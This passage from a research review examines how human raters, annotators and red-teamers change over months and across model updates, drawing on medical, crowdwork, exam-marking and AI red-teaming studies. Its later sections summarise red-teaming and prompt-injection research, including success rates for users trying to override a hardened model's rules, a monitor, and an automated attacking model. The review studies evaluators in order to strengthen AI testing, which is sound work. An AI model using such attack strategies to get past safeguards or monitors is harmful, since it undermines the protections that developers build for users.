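Neither group's detection rate changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Of the 13 doctors, six got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same. Some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 20 examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change in that group. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it. Perhaps they never relied on it much and so had little opportunity to lose the skill.

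Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI for other examinations, and that the effect may disappear after AI is removed. Relearning could produce the same pattern. Most of the Norwegian doctors did dozens or hundreds of unaided examinations in the last phase, and an average over all those examinations could hide a poor first week.

But a Japanese study complicates this explanation. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) analysed 4,712 colonoscopies at a centre where half the rooms had AI. As in Poland, doctors worked both with and without AI during the same period, yet their unaided detection did not decline over three years. Doctors who were good at finding adenomas before AI arrived kept improving without it, while the rest showed no significant change. The study included 53 doctors, according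 to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), far more than either of the other studies. But over three years, doctors could also have improved through ordinary experience, which could have hidden some harm from AI. In their *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura and colleagues accept that studies of this question differ too much in length, participants and methods to settle it.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI does not show how large or lasting the harm is. The review's only evidence of lost skill is the Polish study, and the Norwegian and Japanese results give further reason for caution. Together, the three studies suggest that experienced doctors are unlikely to lose skill rapidly and permanently. A temporary loss of vigilance is still possible, and would matter for a rater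 who switches between transcripts with and without flags.

All of these doctors had learned to work unaided before they used AI, but a crowdworker who sees a model's flags from the first day may never learn to find errors alone. If that person later does badly without the flags, the cause may be a gap in the original training rather than skill loss, and waiting or warming up would not fix that gap.

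## How raters change while they keep working

A rater who works every week is unlikely to lose the skill through disuse, but may still rate differently as the months pass. Suppose the medical rater gives a chatbot's answer about a drug a 3 in January, then sees the same answer in July, doesn't recognise it, and gives it a 4. The developer can't work out what changed by looking only at the two scores.

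### Four causes of change

The rater may have learned, for example, that a dose that looked wrong in January is normal for children. Fatigue could also explain the 4, if the rater skimmed the answer at the end of a long afternoon. Or the rater's standard may have shifted. After six months of bad answers, a mediocre one can look like a 4 to someone who believes they are using the scale as before. The rater may also have changed their mind about a question of values, such as whether a chatbot should answer before telling people to see a doctor.

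These causes should affect a rater's work in different ways:

| Cause | Speed | Accuracy | Agreement with other raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Faster | Rises | Rises if the others learn the same thing |
| Fatigue | Slower, or faster if the rater stops reading carefully | Falls, then recovers after rest | Falls |
| Shifted standard | Little change | Falls if the level of the scores matters | Falls unless everyone shifts together |
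| Changed opinion | Little change | Has no meaning if there is no right answer | May rise or fall |

All four reduce a rater's agreement with their own earlier ratings. A developer who measures only this agreement can't tell whether a rater is improving or getting worse.

The timing of a change gives some clues to its cause, since tiredness should lift overnight and the other changes should not. *Problems in Stabilizing the Judgment Process* (Quellmalz, 1980) made a similar distinction for essay markers. It used "rater drift" for moving away from the agreed criteria within a scoring session, and "scale instability" for applying the criteria differently in different sessions. Later researchers often call both drift.

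### Quick tasks with clear answers

Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, expected the quality of crowdworkers' work to fall over time. They analysed about nine million annotations that Mechanical Turk workers made over periods of three to nine months, and followed everyone who had completed at least 100 tasks. Some workers described parts of photographs, some wrote questions and answers about photographs, and others checked whether those were right. The busiest 1% of the people writing descriptions each did the equivalent of about 45 eight-hour days.

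| Task | Workers followed | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing photographs | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking questions and answers | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

Quality hardly changed, but checkers took about 25% less time per item, down from 4.5 seconds to under 3.4. Among workers who wrote questions and answers, each person's average accuracy on the first five tasks predicted their accuracy at the end with an average error of 3.4 percentage points. Assuming that everyone would do as well as the average worker gave an error of 6.9 points.

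This is good evidence that months of repetition don't necessarily wear people down. But for several reasons, changes that would appear in other work may not show up in tasks like these.

The tasks leave little to learn. People quickly get good at judging whether "the zebras have stripes" describes a photograph, and Hata and colleagues noticed that many workers improved over their first few tasks and then levelled off.

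People who do badly also tend to leave. Only workers with a 95% approval rate on earlier jobs could take part, and only 177 of the 3,913 people who checked answers reached 100 tasks. In a follow-up experiment with 1,134 workers, the researchers randomly set the standard for accepting work at either 96% or 70% accuracy on items with known answers, and varied whether workers could see their score. Average accuracy was between 93% and 95% in all four groups, so people did not adjust their effort to the standard. But of the 267 workers who faced the high standard and could see their score, 200 stopped once they fell below it. A developer who looked only at the remaining workers would see steady quality partly because the others had left.

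The accuracy measure could also have hidden a change, because it relied on a majority vote of other workers. If everyone's standards had shifted together, measured accuracy would have stayed the same. That probably didn't happen, since new workers who voted on 15,000 of the items six months later reached the same verdict 99.3% of the time.

Accuracy is also a poor measure of effort. People's descriptions and questions became slightly more repetitive, and about 7% of the people describing photographs relied on phrases that would fit almost any picture. Such descriptions are accurate but not very useful. A rater who writes "clear and helpful" under every good answer would cause the same problem.

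Some people lapse even on easy tasks. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, examined the records of 2,571 crowdworkers who had each sorted 200 small photographs into ten categories. Only 18 lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy between the first half of the session and the second. Nine of those 18 still passed the attention checks. One worker's accuracy fell to about 15% around the middle of the session and then recovered, but that worker still got nine of the ten checks right.

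Harder work may tire people more. Mou and colleagues cite a study in which 197 radiologists read mammograms. The radiologists correctly cleared 83% of healthy cases (their specificity) in the early morning and 72% in the late morning. The drop alone doesn't prove that they were reading less well, because they may also have caught more cancers by calling more scans suspicious.

### What annotators learn from annotating

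Tasks that require interpretation leave more room for learning. Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026), in *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, studied 25 people who labelled 1,021 AI-written dialogues in which someone tries to influence a teenager. Ten were experts (five psychologists and five communication specialists), and the other 15 were five teachers, five parents and five adolescents. One person from each group labelled each dialogue.

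Annotators marked which of 20 influence techniques, such as flattery, appeared in each dialogue. They also described the speaker's intentions, the teenager's reactions and the possible consequences in their own words. After training on the definitions, each person spent a week labelling 30 dialogues, two weeks on another 174 or 175, and a final week relabelling the first 30 from scratch. This produced labels from before and after the main work for 150 dialogues.

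Annotators worked faster the second time, averaging 5.9 minutes per dialogue instead of 6.6. They used almost the same number of technique labels (1,821 and then 1,816), but on average only 65% of the labels for a technique stayed the same. Labels for techniques with clear signs in the text changed least. Annotators kept about 75% of their labels for flattery, for example, but only 41% for "liking", which they often replaced with the more specific "labelling". The researchers take this as a sign that annotators had learned to separate similar techniques.

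The experts made most of the measurable gains. The table reports agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, and the other rows show the average number of items per dialogue.

| | Experts, before | Experts, after | Others, before | Others, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters | 0.383 | 0.405 | 0.290 | 0.286 |
| Intentions described | 1.49 | 1.91 | 1.69 | 1.62 |
| Reactions described | 1.40 | 1.83 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
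| Consequences described | 2.28 | 3.27 | 2.45 | 2.51 |

Across all 25 people, agreement rose only from 0.319 to 0.327, which was not statistically significant. Experts were more consistent with their own earlier labels (0.51 against 0.39). Second-round descriptions tended to be broader and more detailed in every group, especially among experts. Perhaps people who already know a subject can fit new cases into what they know, while beginners are still learning the definitions. With only ten experts, though, a few diligent people could account for much of the difference.

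Markiewicz and colleagues then tested whether the later labels were more useful for training AI. They gave labelled dialogues to language models and scored how well each model's choice of techniques matched the annotators' choices on the main set, where 1 is a perfect match. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.521 when its prompt contained 30 examples with the early labels, and 0.536 with the late ones. With only three examples, the difference almost disappeared. Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller model, scored 0.268 after further training with the early labels and 0.275 with the late ones. These results used labels that at least three of the five annotators had chosen. When the threshold was at least two annotators, there was no clear difference between early and late labels.

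Even this small improvement doesn't show that the later labels were better. The same annotators had labelled the main set, after a first round and a question-and-answer session. If that session or the early part of the main work changed their standard, their late labels would match the main set better than their early ones did, even if the new standard was no better.

The researchers acknowledge that the experiment had no correct answers to settle this. It also had no comparison group that labelled the 30 dialogues twice and did nothing in between. Such a group might have worked faster the second time too, because they had seen the dialogues before, and they would have changed some labels.

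The annotators felt more competent (d = 0.57) and more confident (d = 0.39). This is weak evidence of learning, because the people Clark's team trained to spot machine-written text gained far more confidence than accuracy. The annotators also reported a heavier workload at the end (61 out of 120, up from 51) and rated their own performance lower. The researchers suggest that people who learn more become more aware of their mistakes. But the annotators had labelled more than 230 dialogues in four weeks, so they may just have been tired.

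### How often raters contradict themselves

The 65% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how much people's labels vary anyway. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) asked crowdworkers to label the same items twice, two weeks apart. Sixteen people finished, labelling 50 items in each of four tasks. They chose the same label both times for 74% of items overall, from 69% when judging whether a text was positive or negative to 81% on a question of grammar. The figure for offensive language was also 74%, but that task had only two labels, so more of the agreement could be chance. An earlier study of hate speech, *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023), found a very similar level of consistency.

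The researchers gave those 16 people no training or labelling work between the two rounds, so a large share of changed labels, like the one in the Polish study, doesn't by itself show that anyone learned. The percentages aren't directly comparable, because Markiewicz's annotators could choose several of 20 techniques, and *Consistency is Key* used items that earlier annotators had disagreed about. Ordinary items would probably have given higher figures.

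People seem to judge the same item less consistently when more time passes between judgments. *Consistency is Key* describes two earlier experiments on this. In one, people matched words between a text and its translation, and their agreement with their own earlier answers fell steadily as the gap grew from one week to two weeks to a month. In the other, people's ratings became less consistent as the gap grew from minutes to days.

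In principle, comparing how often raters agree with each other and with their own earlier labels could help explain why labels differ. Raters who agree with themselves but not with each other probably hold different views. If both kinds of agreement are low, the item may be ambiguous or the work careless. If raters agree with each other but not with their own earlier labels, public opinion may have changed, as it did on some questions after the #MeToo movement. The researchers tested part of this scheme by having two experts sort items into straightforward, ambiguous and subjective. The experts' categories did not match the patterns of agreement, and the two often disagreed with each other about the categories. For now, a developer can't rely on agreement figures to distinguish a changed opinion from a confusing question.

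#### Steps and labels

Some parts of a judgement are steadier than others. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into episodes and gave each episode one of seven labels, such as "exchange" or "return". The expert did this three times for each myth, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. Kappa for agreement on where episodes began was 0.47 to 0.73, depending on the myth, but only 0.17 to 0.29 for agreement on the labels. In two of the myths, the expert often started the same label one step earlier or later than before.

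The expert had invented the labels, so unfamiliarity with them can't be the reason. But this is an extreme case because the labels had no written definitions, and it involved only one person. If the pattern holds for agent transcripts, the medical rater might flag the same steps in January and July but call one of them a minor error the first time and a serious one the second.

#### Seven batches of tweets

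Agreement can also fall during a single project. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three students label tweets in Setswana, their native language, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or unclear. After two practice rounds with discussion, the students labeled seven batches of about 500 tweets each. Their agreement fell from a kappa of 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, with the largest drop between the fourth and fifth batches.

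Rushing does not explain the fall in agreement. The students sped up most early on, while agreement was still high, and they spent no less time on the tweets they disagreed about than on others. Tweets in which the language was harder to identify caused no more disagreement, and length made little difference. However, two of the students began giving the same label many times in a row, which suggests that they were paying less attention.

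The strongest predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students labelled a tweet. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all three labelled within a minute of each other, and 0.65 when the labels were more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who work at the same time are in a similar state of mind and interpret borderline cases alike. They point out that the later batches overlapped with tests and deadlines, so the students spread their work over more days.

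The students may have agreed more at first partly because they were sitting together and talking, although the software didn't show them each other's labels. They labeled about 900 tweets within a minute of each other, and at roughly 10 to 20 seconds per tweet, they must have moved through long stretches of the work in step. If they were talking, the later fall in agreement would reflect independent work as well as tiredness or drift. The timing of the labels is also closely tied to the batch, because the students did the early batches quickly and the last one over a month. Without correct answers, we can't tell whether the late labels were any worse.

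### Severity among examiners

Exam boards have studied shifting standards for longer than AI developers have, because a student's mark shouldn't depend on when an examiner reads the essay. Like AI raters, examiners apply a written scale to one text after another, usually after training with sample answers. But students' work may change less from year to year than the output of AI models.

Individual examiners are hard to predict. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) followed a large group who marked the writing paper of a national exam in English as a foreign language between 2002 and 2014. Their severity and consistency both varied from year to year, and past results became less useful for prediction as examiners joined and left. Experience may not help. Leckie and Baird (2011), in *Rater effects on essay scoring*, found that novices, experienced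 examiners and team leaders were about equally accurate, and that individual examiners' accuracy varied over time.

Drift can bring raters closer together. Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, tracked examiners over five periods in which team leaders received reports on severity and passed them on. The examiners' severity moved towards the average. Feedback may have caused this, but the planned test of its effect failed. Convergence increases agreement whether or not the average is right. If most of the examiners were too generous, the strict ones would have become less accurate as they moved towards the average.

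Changes in how markers score can have a tiny total effect on students' results. *Scoring Stability in a Large‐Scale Assessment Program* (Palermo, Bunch and Ridge, 2019) studied marking across several rounds of a large testing programme. According to Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program*, mathematics marking was relatively stable, while markers became slightly stricter on short answers in English. On essays, they became stricter on some qualities and more lenient on others. Together, these shifts changed students' final scores by less than one point on scales of 432 to 582 points.

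Rater drift could do more harm in a safety evaluation than in an exam. A student's final score combines many answers, so shifts in different directions can cancel out. But a safety evaluation may depend on a single item, such as whether an answer could help someone make a weapon, and a small shift in how raters score that item could change the result.

### A year of feedback at IBM

These people mostly judged finished texts. Annotators at IBM had a more complicated job. They questioned a chatbot that answers from documents, marked which of the passages it had found were relevant, searched for better ones and corrected its replies. IBM wanted long, difficult conversations for testing other systems. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) followed two groups for about a year. Seven internal annotators could message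 or meet the researchers whenever they needed to. Forty external annotators worked for another company, whose representative relayed all instructions, questions and feedback.

In the pilot, both groups produced conversations that were too easy. The researchers told them this, gave them improved examples, and added hints and a checklist to the software. The table shows averages per conversation.

| | External, pilot | Internal, pilot | External, later | Internal, later |
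|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 4.0 | 3.7 | 4.2 | 7.6 |
| Replies corrected | 1.1 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| Searches | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.2 | 12.7 |
| Different relevant passages | 4.5 | 4.0 | 7.3 | 17.1 |

Both groups improved, and the internal group improved more. But much of the final gap, 7.0 against 3.0, exists because the internal annotators wrote longer conversations. The difference is smaller as a share of the chatbot's replies, of which the internal group corrected 92% and the external group 71%. The later figures also overstate the external group's performance, because the outside company had already rejected 309 of the group's 800 conversations. Internal annotators then reviewed the work and accepted 87% of their own group's conversations and 69% of the external group's.

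Rosenthal and colleagues plausibly conclude that closer contact produces better work, but the groups differed in other ways that could have had the same effect. IBM paid internal annotators by the hour, which rewards care, while external annotators earned money for each accepted conversation, which rewards speed. Five of the seven internal annotators had at least five years' annotation experience, compared with four of the 24 external annotators who answered a survey. The reviewers may also have favoured their own group. The researchers acknowledge the problems with pay and reviewing, and note that they were also learning about the task during the year. The instructions and software changed for everybody after the pilot, so it's also unclear how much of either group's improvement came from feedback and practice.

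The survey is clearer evidence against relying on practice alone. Annotators were supposed to deal with the passages before correcting the reply, because a correction based on the wrong documents is of little use. All seven internal annotators described the steps in the right order, but three of the ten external annotators who had made more than 100 conversations did not. They had apparently repeated the wrong procedure dozens of times without anyone noticing. Some of those who got the order wrong had also rated their understanding of the technology highly.

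### Which kinds of rating change

The type of task explains much of the difference between these findings. If the answer is obvious, as in checking a description of a zebra, people have little to learn after the first few items and little room for their standards to shift, so practice mainly makes them faster. Judgements of degree and fine distinctions between categories are less stable, as Markiewicz's annotators and the essay examiners show. The contrast between mathematics and essays is the best evidence for this pattern, because both came from the same testing programme. In a job with many steps, like the one at IBM, people can improve a lot, but they can also settle into a wrong procedure if nobody checks how they work.

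The medical rater's job includes all three kinds of work. After six months, the rater will probably still mark down every dose without a unit, and do it faster. The rater's scores for how much an omission could hurt a patient are more likely to have changed. When the rater starts rating agent transcripts, a bad habit such as reading the closing message first could last for months unless someone watches the rater work through a transcript.

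Individual raters can change more than their average does. The average accuracy of Hata's workers changed by about one percentage point, but the typical worker's accuracy changed by about three, up for some and down for others. These changes cancel out if a developer combines the scores of many raters, but less so if only two or three people rate each answer.

When raters' standards all shift in the same direction, averaging their scores doesn't cancel out the shift. Everyone on a project sees the chatbot improve and may come to expect more of it. A new model could then get the same average score in July as the old one did in January, even though its answers are better. The developer would conclude that the model had made no progress, unless some of January's answers were mixed in with July's without the raters being told.

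## What red-teamers learn and whether it carries over to new models

Developers usually try to fix the failures that red-teamers find, so the next model is harder to break in the ways the red-teamers know best. Suppose a pharmacist who tests a medical chatbot finds ten serious failures in January and two in the new version in July. The pharmacist may have lost skill, or may be just as skilled but testing a model that is harder to break.

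### Four parts of the skill

By the end of January, the pharmacist has learned about a particular weakness in this chatbot, which leaves out safety warnings when a request looks like part of a story. The pharmacist has also picked up a general search strategy of starting from a request the chatbot half-answers, changing one thing at a time, and moving on if nothing works. Domain knowledge, such as which drugs are dangerous together, comes from years in a pharmacy. The pharmacist also has to judge which answers are harmful enough to report.

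Domain knowledge and judgement matter in red-teaming, though they are easier to overlook than persistence and cunning. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early Anthropic exercise in which some crowdworkers asked for instructions for making bombs or illegal drugs. The researchers didn't know whether those workers had the expertise to tell a dangerous answer from a useless one. Domain knowledge may also affect which attacks people think of trying. The models had learned partly from computer code, but the researchers saw no attacks that asked for malicious code, and they suggest that more experts might have tried some.

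People also disagreed about how well an attack had worked. Three reviewers read each of 1,000 conversations and rated the attack's success. On a five-point scale, agreement among the reviewers and the original attacker was low (a kappa of 0.32). It was 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure, and at most 0.55 among the reviewers alone. Two red-teamers could therefore get the same answer from a chatbot but only one might report it.

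### Obsolescence and decay

A red-teamer's knowledge becomes obsolete when a change in the target makes it useless, and decays when the red-teamer forgets it. The pharmacist might remember the story trick perfectly in July and find that it no longer works. Or the chatbot might be unchanged, but the pharmacist might have forgotten how to search for weaknesses after six months of other work.

A 2026 exercise at OpenAI shows how much results can depend on the target. Chatbots get instructions from several sources, some of which should outrank others. If a company tells its chatbot never to reveal a PIN, for example, the chatbot should keep it secret even when a user asks. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained a hardened version of GPT-5-Mini that better resisted users' attempts to override such rules. They then recruited 127 remote workers in the United States, with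 qualifications from high school diplomas to PhDs, to attack the original model, the hardened version, and the hardened version with a monitor that checked its replies for violations.

| Target | Tasks | Average attempts per task | Tasks in which the attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 271 | 33 | 36.2% |
| Hardened model | 265 | 52 | 11.7% |
| Hardened model with monitor | 268 | 43 | 7.1% |

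The workers all came from the same group, so the difference in success rates is by far most likely due to the models they attacked. A red-teamer who moved from the original model to the hardened one could expect to succeed about a third as often, even with no loss of skill. Guo and colleagues attribute the larger number of attempts on the hardened model to greater effort. That may be partly right, but people can stop once they succeed, so the average number of attempts would rise on a harder model anyway.

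Each worker had ten assignments, which would make 1,270 in total, but the table covers only 804, and the researchers don't explain the difference. The three targets have nearly equal numbers of assignments, so the missing ones probably don't account for the large gap in success.

The exercise mostly tested people's ability to search for attacks that worked. Computer code decided whether an attack had succeeded, so nobody had to judge harm, and the tasks (such as getting a chatbot to say a banned word) needed little domain knowledge. Even so, the averages can't show whether people learned from their failures or just kept trying different things. On the original model, people succeeded in about 1.5% of attempts. Someone who made 33 independent attempts at that rate would succeed at least once about 39% of the time, close to the actual 36%.

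### What a new model makes obsolete

Knowledge of particular weaknesses goes out of date fastest. Just after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who attacked language models for *Summon a demon and bind it* (2025). They sorted the interviewees' methods into 12 general strategies and 35 specific techniques, and observed that techniques often become outdated sooner than strategies. Dolan (2025), in *LLM red teamers*, quotes Inie as saying two years later that the exact wording of an attack is unlikely to work on a different model, while the strategies behind it "typically transfer much better".

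These are informed impressions, since the researchers didn't ask their interviewees to attack a later model. But the history of prompt injection, or slipping instructions into text that a model is supposed to process as data, gives them some support. One interviewee noticed that the classic form of this attack didn't seem to work on Anthropic's model, and wondered whether it had lasted only from early to late 2022. Prompt injection in general lasted much longer. In an internal test that Guo and colleagues ran for their 2026 study, GPT-5-Mini resisted only 44% of prompt-injection attacks before its extra training. It resisted all of them afterward, but the test used a fixed set of attacks, and a person could try new ones.

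*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested a model's resistance to old prompts separately from its resistance to human attackers. Forty red-teamers attacked o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, at five levels of reasoning effort. They wrote 20 successful prompts for each level, and the researchers then tested how well those prompts worked at the other levels. The red-teamers needed the most attempts to break the model at the highest level, but the top three levels were about equally resistant to prompts written for other levels. A developer who only replayed old prompts would have missed that the highest level was harder for people to break. A change in reasoning effort is smaller than most changes between models, so old prompts may work less well after a real update.

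Domain knowledge stays true when a developer updates a model, but it may no longer be enough. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) warns that as models become more capable, people will need more knowledge to judge the risks of a model's output. A pharmacist can easily spot a wrong dose in a short answer, but may need a specialist's help to tell whether a new version's treatment plan for a patient with a rare kidney disease is dangerous.

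A red-teamer's judgement of harm carries over to a new model as long as the definition of harm and the kind of product stay the same, but these often change. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compares four widely used sets of attack prompts. One defines harm by what people preferred, another by whether the output broke the model's safety rules, and a third by a list of categories such as violence and self-harm. A red-teamer who moved between these projects would have to relearn what counts as a success, even if the model were the same.

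The researchers also interviewed 22 people who build or use such datasets. The interviewees' professional backgrounds affected whether they treated red-teaming as exploration or as classification, and their ideas of risk led them to overlook who was using the system and in what context. This could limit how well their skills transfer, because someone who has learned to look for a single shocking answer may not notice a chatbot that gives mildly bad advice in every turn of a long conversation.

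The table below combines this evidence with what research on other kinds of work suggests about forgetting. The last column is less certain because none of these studies measured skill decay in red-teamers.

| Part of the skill | After a model update | After six months without practice |
|---|---|---|
| Particular weaknesses | Much of it stops working | Forgetting matters little if the weaknesses are gone |
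| Search strategy | Mostly still useful | Probably fades, at an unknown rate |
| Domain knowledge | Still true, but may not be enough | Little loss if the person uses it in another job |
| Judgement of harm | Still useful if the definition and product stay the same | May fade, or change as a rater's standard does |

Automation can also make a skill obsolete by doing the same job better. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained to attack other models. Its developers took test scenarios for which people had written attacks, removed those attacks, and had the model write its own. The model's attacks succeeded substantially more often than the human-written ones. The developers add that people may still find scenarios or kinds of attack that the model would miss. If so, skill at writing good attacks for a given scenario will lose value faster than skill at noticing which scenarios are worth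 testing.

### Differences between people

Some people are much better at red-teaming than others. Ganguli and colleagues had 324 crowdworkers make 38,961 attacks on several models, and about 50 of the workers made some 80% of the attacks. The researchers used another model to score how harmful the replies were. They estimated each worker's effectiveness from those scores and found that some workers were clearly better than average and others clearly worse.

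The workers received no training beyond the instructions, so training can't explain these differences. Practice might explain part of them, but people who are good at a task may also choose to do more of it. It's unclear how much a person's success on one model predicts success on another. The researchers assigned models to workers at random, so the same design could answer that question, but they used their estimates only to check that a few unusual workers hadn't distorted the comparison between models.

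Red-teamers can make many attacks without getting much practice. Most workers earned a fixed amount for every five conversations, and some wrote a template for requesting insults and filled it in with different groups and letters. They could make hundreds of attacks that way without learning anything about searching for weaknesses. The workers' 38,961 attempts also didn't include every kind of attack that worked. Anthropic's researchers found another when they tested their models informally.

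### What red-teamers practise

Red-teamers who choose their own attacks tend to pick familiar or easy ones. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) tried to prevent this by giving 225 red-teamers specific assignments. Software generated each assignment by combining a safety rule to break, a level of aggression and a type of use, such as entertainment. For rules about hate speech and stereotypes, it also named a demographic group to target. The red-teamers chose the topics themselves and produced 8,360 conversations in total.

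*STAR* also separated attacking the chatbot from judging harm. The red-teamers gave a first opinion on whether the chatbot had broken a rule, but two other people made the main judgement. Medical professionals judged medical rules, fact-checkers judged rules about public debate, and members of the targeted group judged hate speech. If the two ratings were at least two steps apart on a four-point scale, another person read the raters' reasons and gave a further rating. A red-teamer can therefore be good at searching for failures without being an expert in every kind of harm.

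The researchers sorted conversations from four sources into 20 topic groups to see what the assignments achieved. The sources were *STAR*, Anthropic's exercise, an exercise at the DEFCON hacking conference, and real conversations that users flagged because a chatbot behaved badly. *STAR* conversations were mostly about the assigned subjects, such as gender, race and medicine. In Anthropic's exercise, people more often asked for help with crimes or for explicit stories.

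None of the three exercises matched the flagged conversations well. About 44% of the flagged conversations fell into two groups, one about advice and recommendations and the other about images and software, but those two groups contained no more than 1.3% of the conversations from any exercise. Some mismatch is to be expected, because *STAR* deliberately targeted social harms and users may flag a chatbot for being useless as well as for being harmful. Still, a red-teamer could work through thousands of assignments without practising on the kinds of conversation that users complain about most.

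#### Examples and definitions in instructions

For red-teamers who get no course, the written instructions are often the only training. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 earlier works, showing how much these instructions vary, and also tested whether the variation matters. They took instructions from five real exercises with human red-teamers and rewrote each to cover three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. For each version, an AI agent wrote 100 attacks on each of five models. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 produced a usable result.

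| Instructions | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| With examples | 21.7% |
| Without examples | 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm | 15.1% |
| Without definitions of harm | 18.7% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |

Success was higher with instructions that included examples and lower with instructions that included definitions. Both patterns also appeared when a stronger model did the attacking. However, the researchers compared five original sets of instructions without adding or removing examples and definitions themselves, so other differences between the sets could have caused the gaps. The result for definitions is also statistically weaker than the others (p = 0.042).

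No people took part in this experiment, and there are good reasons to think people would respond differently. Feffer and colleagues suggest that a formal definition of harm may trigger an AI model's safety training and make it refuse. A human red-teamer who reads a definition of hate speech is unlikely to refuse the job, and may become better at recognising a success. Examples could well help people, as they seemed to help the agents, but people might also copy them too closely and stop looking for anything new. Unlike a person, the agent didn't build up experience from one attack to the next. The study is a reason to test instructions on people, but it is very weak evidence about what people would learn from them.

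### How practitioners say they learn

Many of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed shared attacks on Twitter, Reddit and Discord, and tried slight variations on each other's ideas. Several relied on intuition about what a model would and wouldn't do. Many had no organised way of recording what they tried, though they thought they should have one. Without a record, a forgotten attack is lost, and nobody can check which weaknesses an update has removed.

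Experience with other systems did not help much. A member of one professional red team said the team had started with an academic framework for attacking earlier kinds of AI. When it moved on to models that produce text, it "went back to square one" and did what Twitter users had been doing for months. Inie told Dolan that traditional cybersecurity experts also had very little advantage. The interviews took place when chatbots were new to everyone, so moving from one chatbot to another should be easier today. The researchers also recruited people who were active online, and these people may rely on online communities more than other red-teamers do.

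Red-teaming practices vary between companies. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or closely related work. More than half had under a year's experience, and the most experienced had four years. At a large social media company, the four members of one team each monitored a different list of keywords, and the team discussed only those keywords. This might teach people a lot about how a system handles certain words, but it gives them little practice at searching for unknown problems. An outsourced red-teamer said that his company looked for "high-quality users" and trained them to work as attackers alongside the professionals. Another interviewee began each working day by reading about new AI technology and possible threats, which is one way to keep up as the systems being tested change.

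There is no sign of a standard training course for red-teamers. OpenAI says it gives its outside red-teamers instructions on the model, its existing safeguards, the priorities for testing and how to record results. These instructions are specific to one model, and much of their content will be out of date for the next. *Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation* (Qian, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues, 2026), a workshop summary, lists collections of practice scenarios and ways to calibrate automated tests against human experts among the things still to be developed.

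### A trial of prompt training

The closest thing to a controlled test of red-team training is an experiment by Ma, Peng and colleagues (2025) in which people learned to write ordinary prompts. *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?* argues that people should learn to state their requirements clearly and completely, and leave tricks of wording to software. Requirements stay the same even if a new model works best with different wording. The distinction between requirements and wording is similar to the one between a red-teamer's strategies and techniques.

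The researchers randomly assigned 30 novices to one of two training groups. Both groups saw examples of what an app did and had to write a prompt that would make a language model reproduce the app. The requirements group practised listing what the app should do, and a tutoring program pointed out anything missing or wrong. The comparison group watched a 20-minute video on writing prompts and then practised with ChatGPT. Both kinds of training lasted 40 minutes and used a Tetris game and an email proofreader. The tests before and after used other apps, such as a noughts and crosses game and a travel adviser.

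The requirements group's average score rose from 22% to 41%, while the comparison group's rose by less than one percentage point from 25%. The apps in the final test were new, so this is evidence of near transfer. Half of the score was for listing the right requirements, which is what the training taught, and that half rose by 25 points. The other half, which measured how well the resulting app worked, rose by 13 points. The requirements group also spent longer on the final test (19 minutes against 14) and wrote much longer prompts, so some of the gain may have come from extra effort.

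Ma and colleagues then ran the same prompts on o3-mini, a newer model. Prompts with better requirements still tended to produce better apps, and the correlation was slightly higher than on the original model (0.80 against 0.71). But the researchers didn't ask the participants to write more prompts for o3-mini, and they didn't test anyone again after a delay.

Red-teaming differs from this task because a red-teamer wants something the developer has trained the model to withhold. Stating a request plainly helps when the model will readily meet it, but in red-teaming a plain request is the one most likely to fail. The comparison group's result may be more relevant. Its members practised by trying things on ChatGPT and looking at the replies, as many red-teamers do, and they learned almost nothing that the test could detect. Some found the replies too unpredictable to learn from. Forty minutes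 is a short time, and red-teamers often get a clearer signal of success than novices trying to copy an app. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that practice on a live model is enough to teach beginners a search strategy.

### Retention

A brief search found no study that retested trained AI red-teamers after a delay or on an unfamiliar system. The OpenAI exercises come closest to testing transfer because people attacked more than one target, but their purpose was to compare models. To study the participants instead, researchers would have to train them first and separate their skill from the difficulty of each target.

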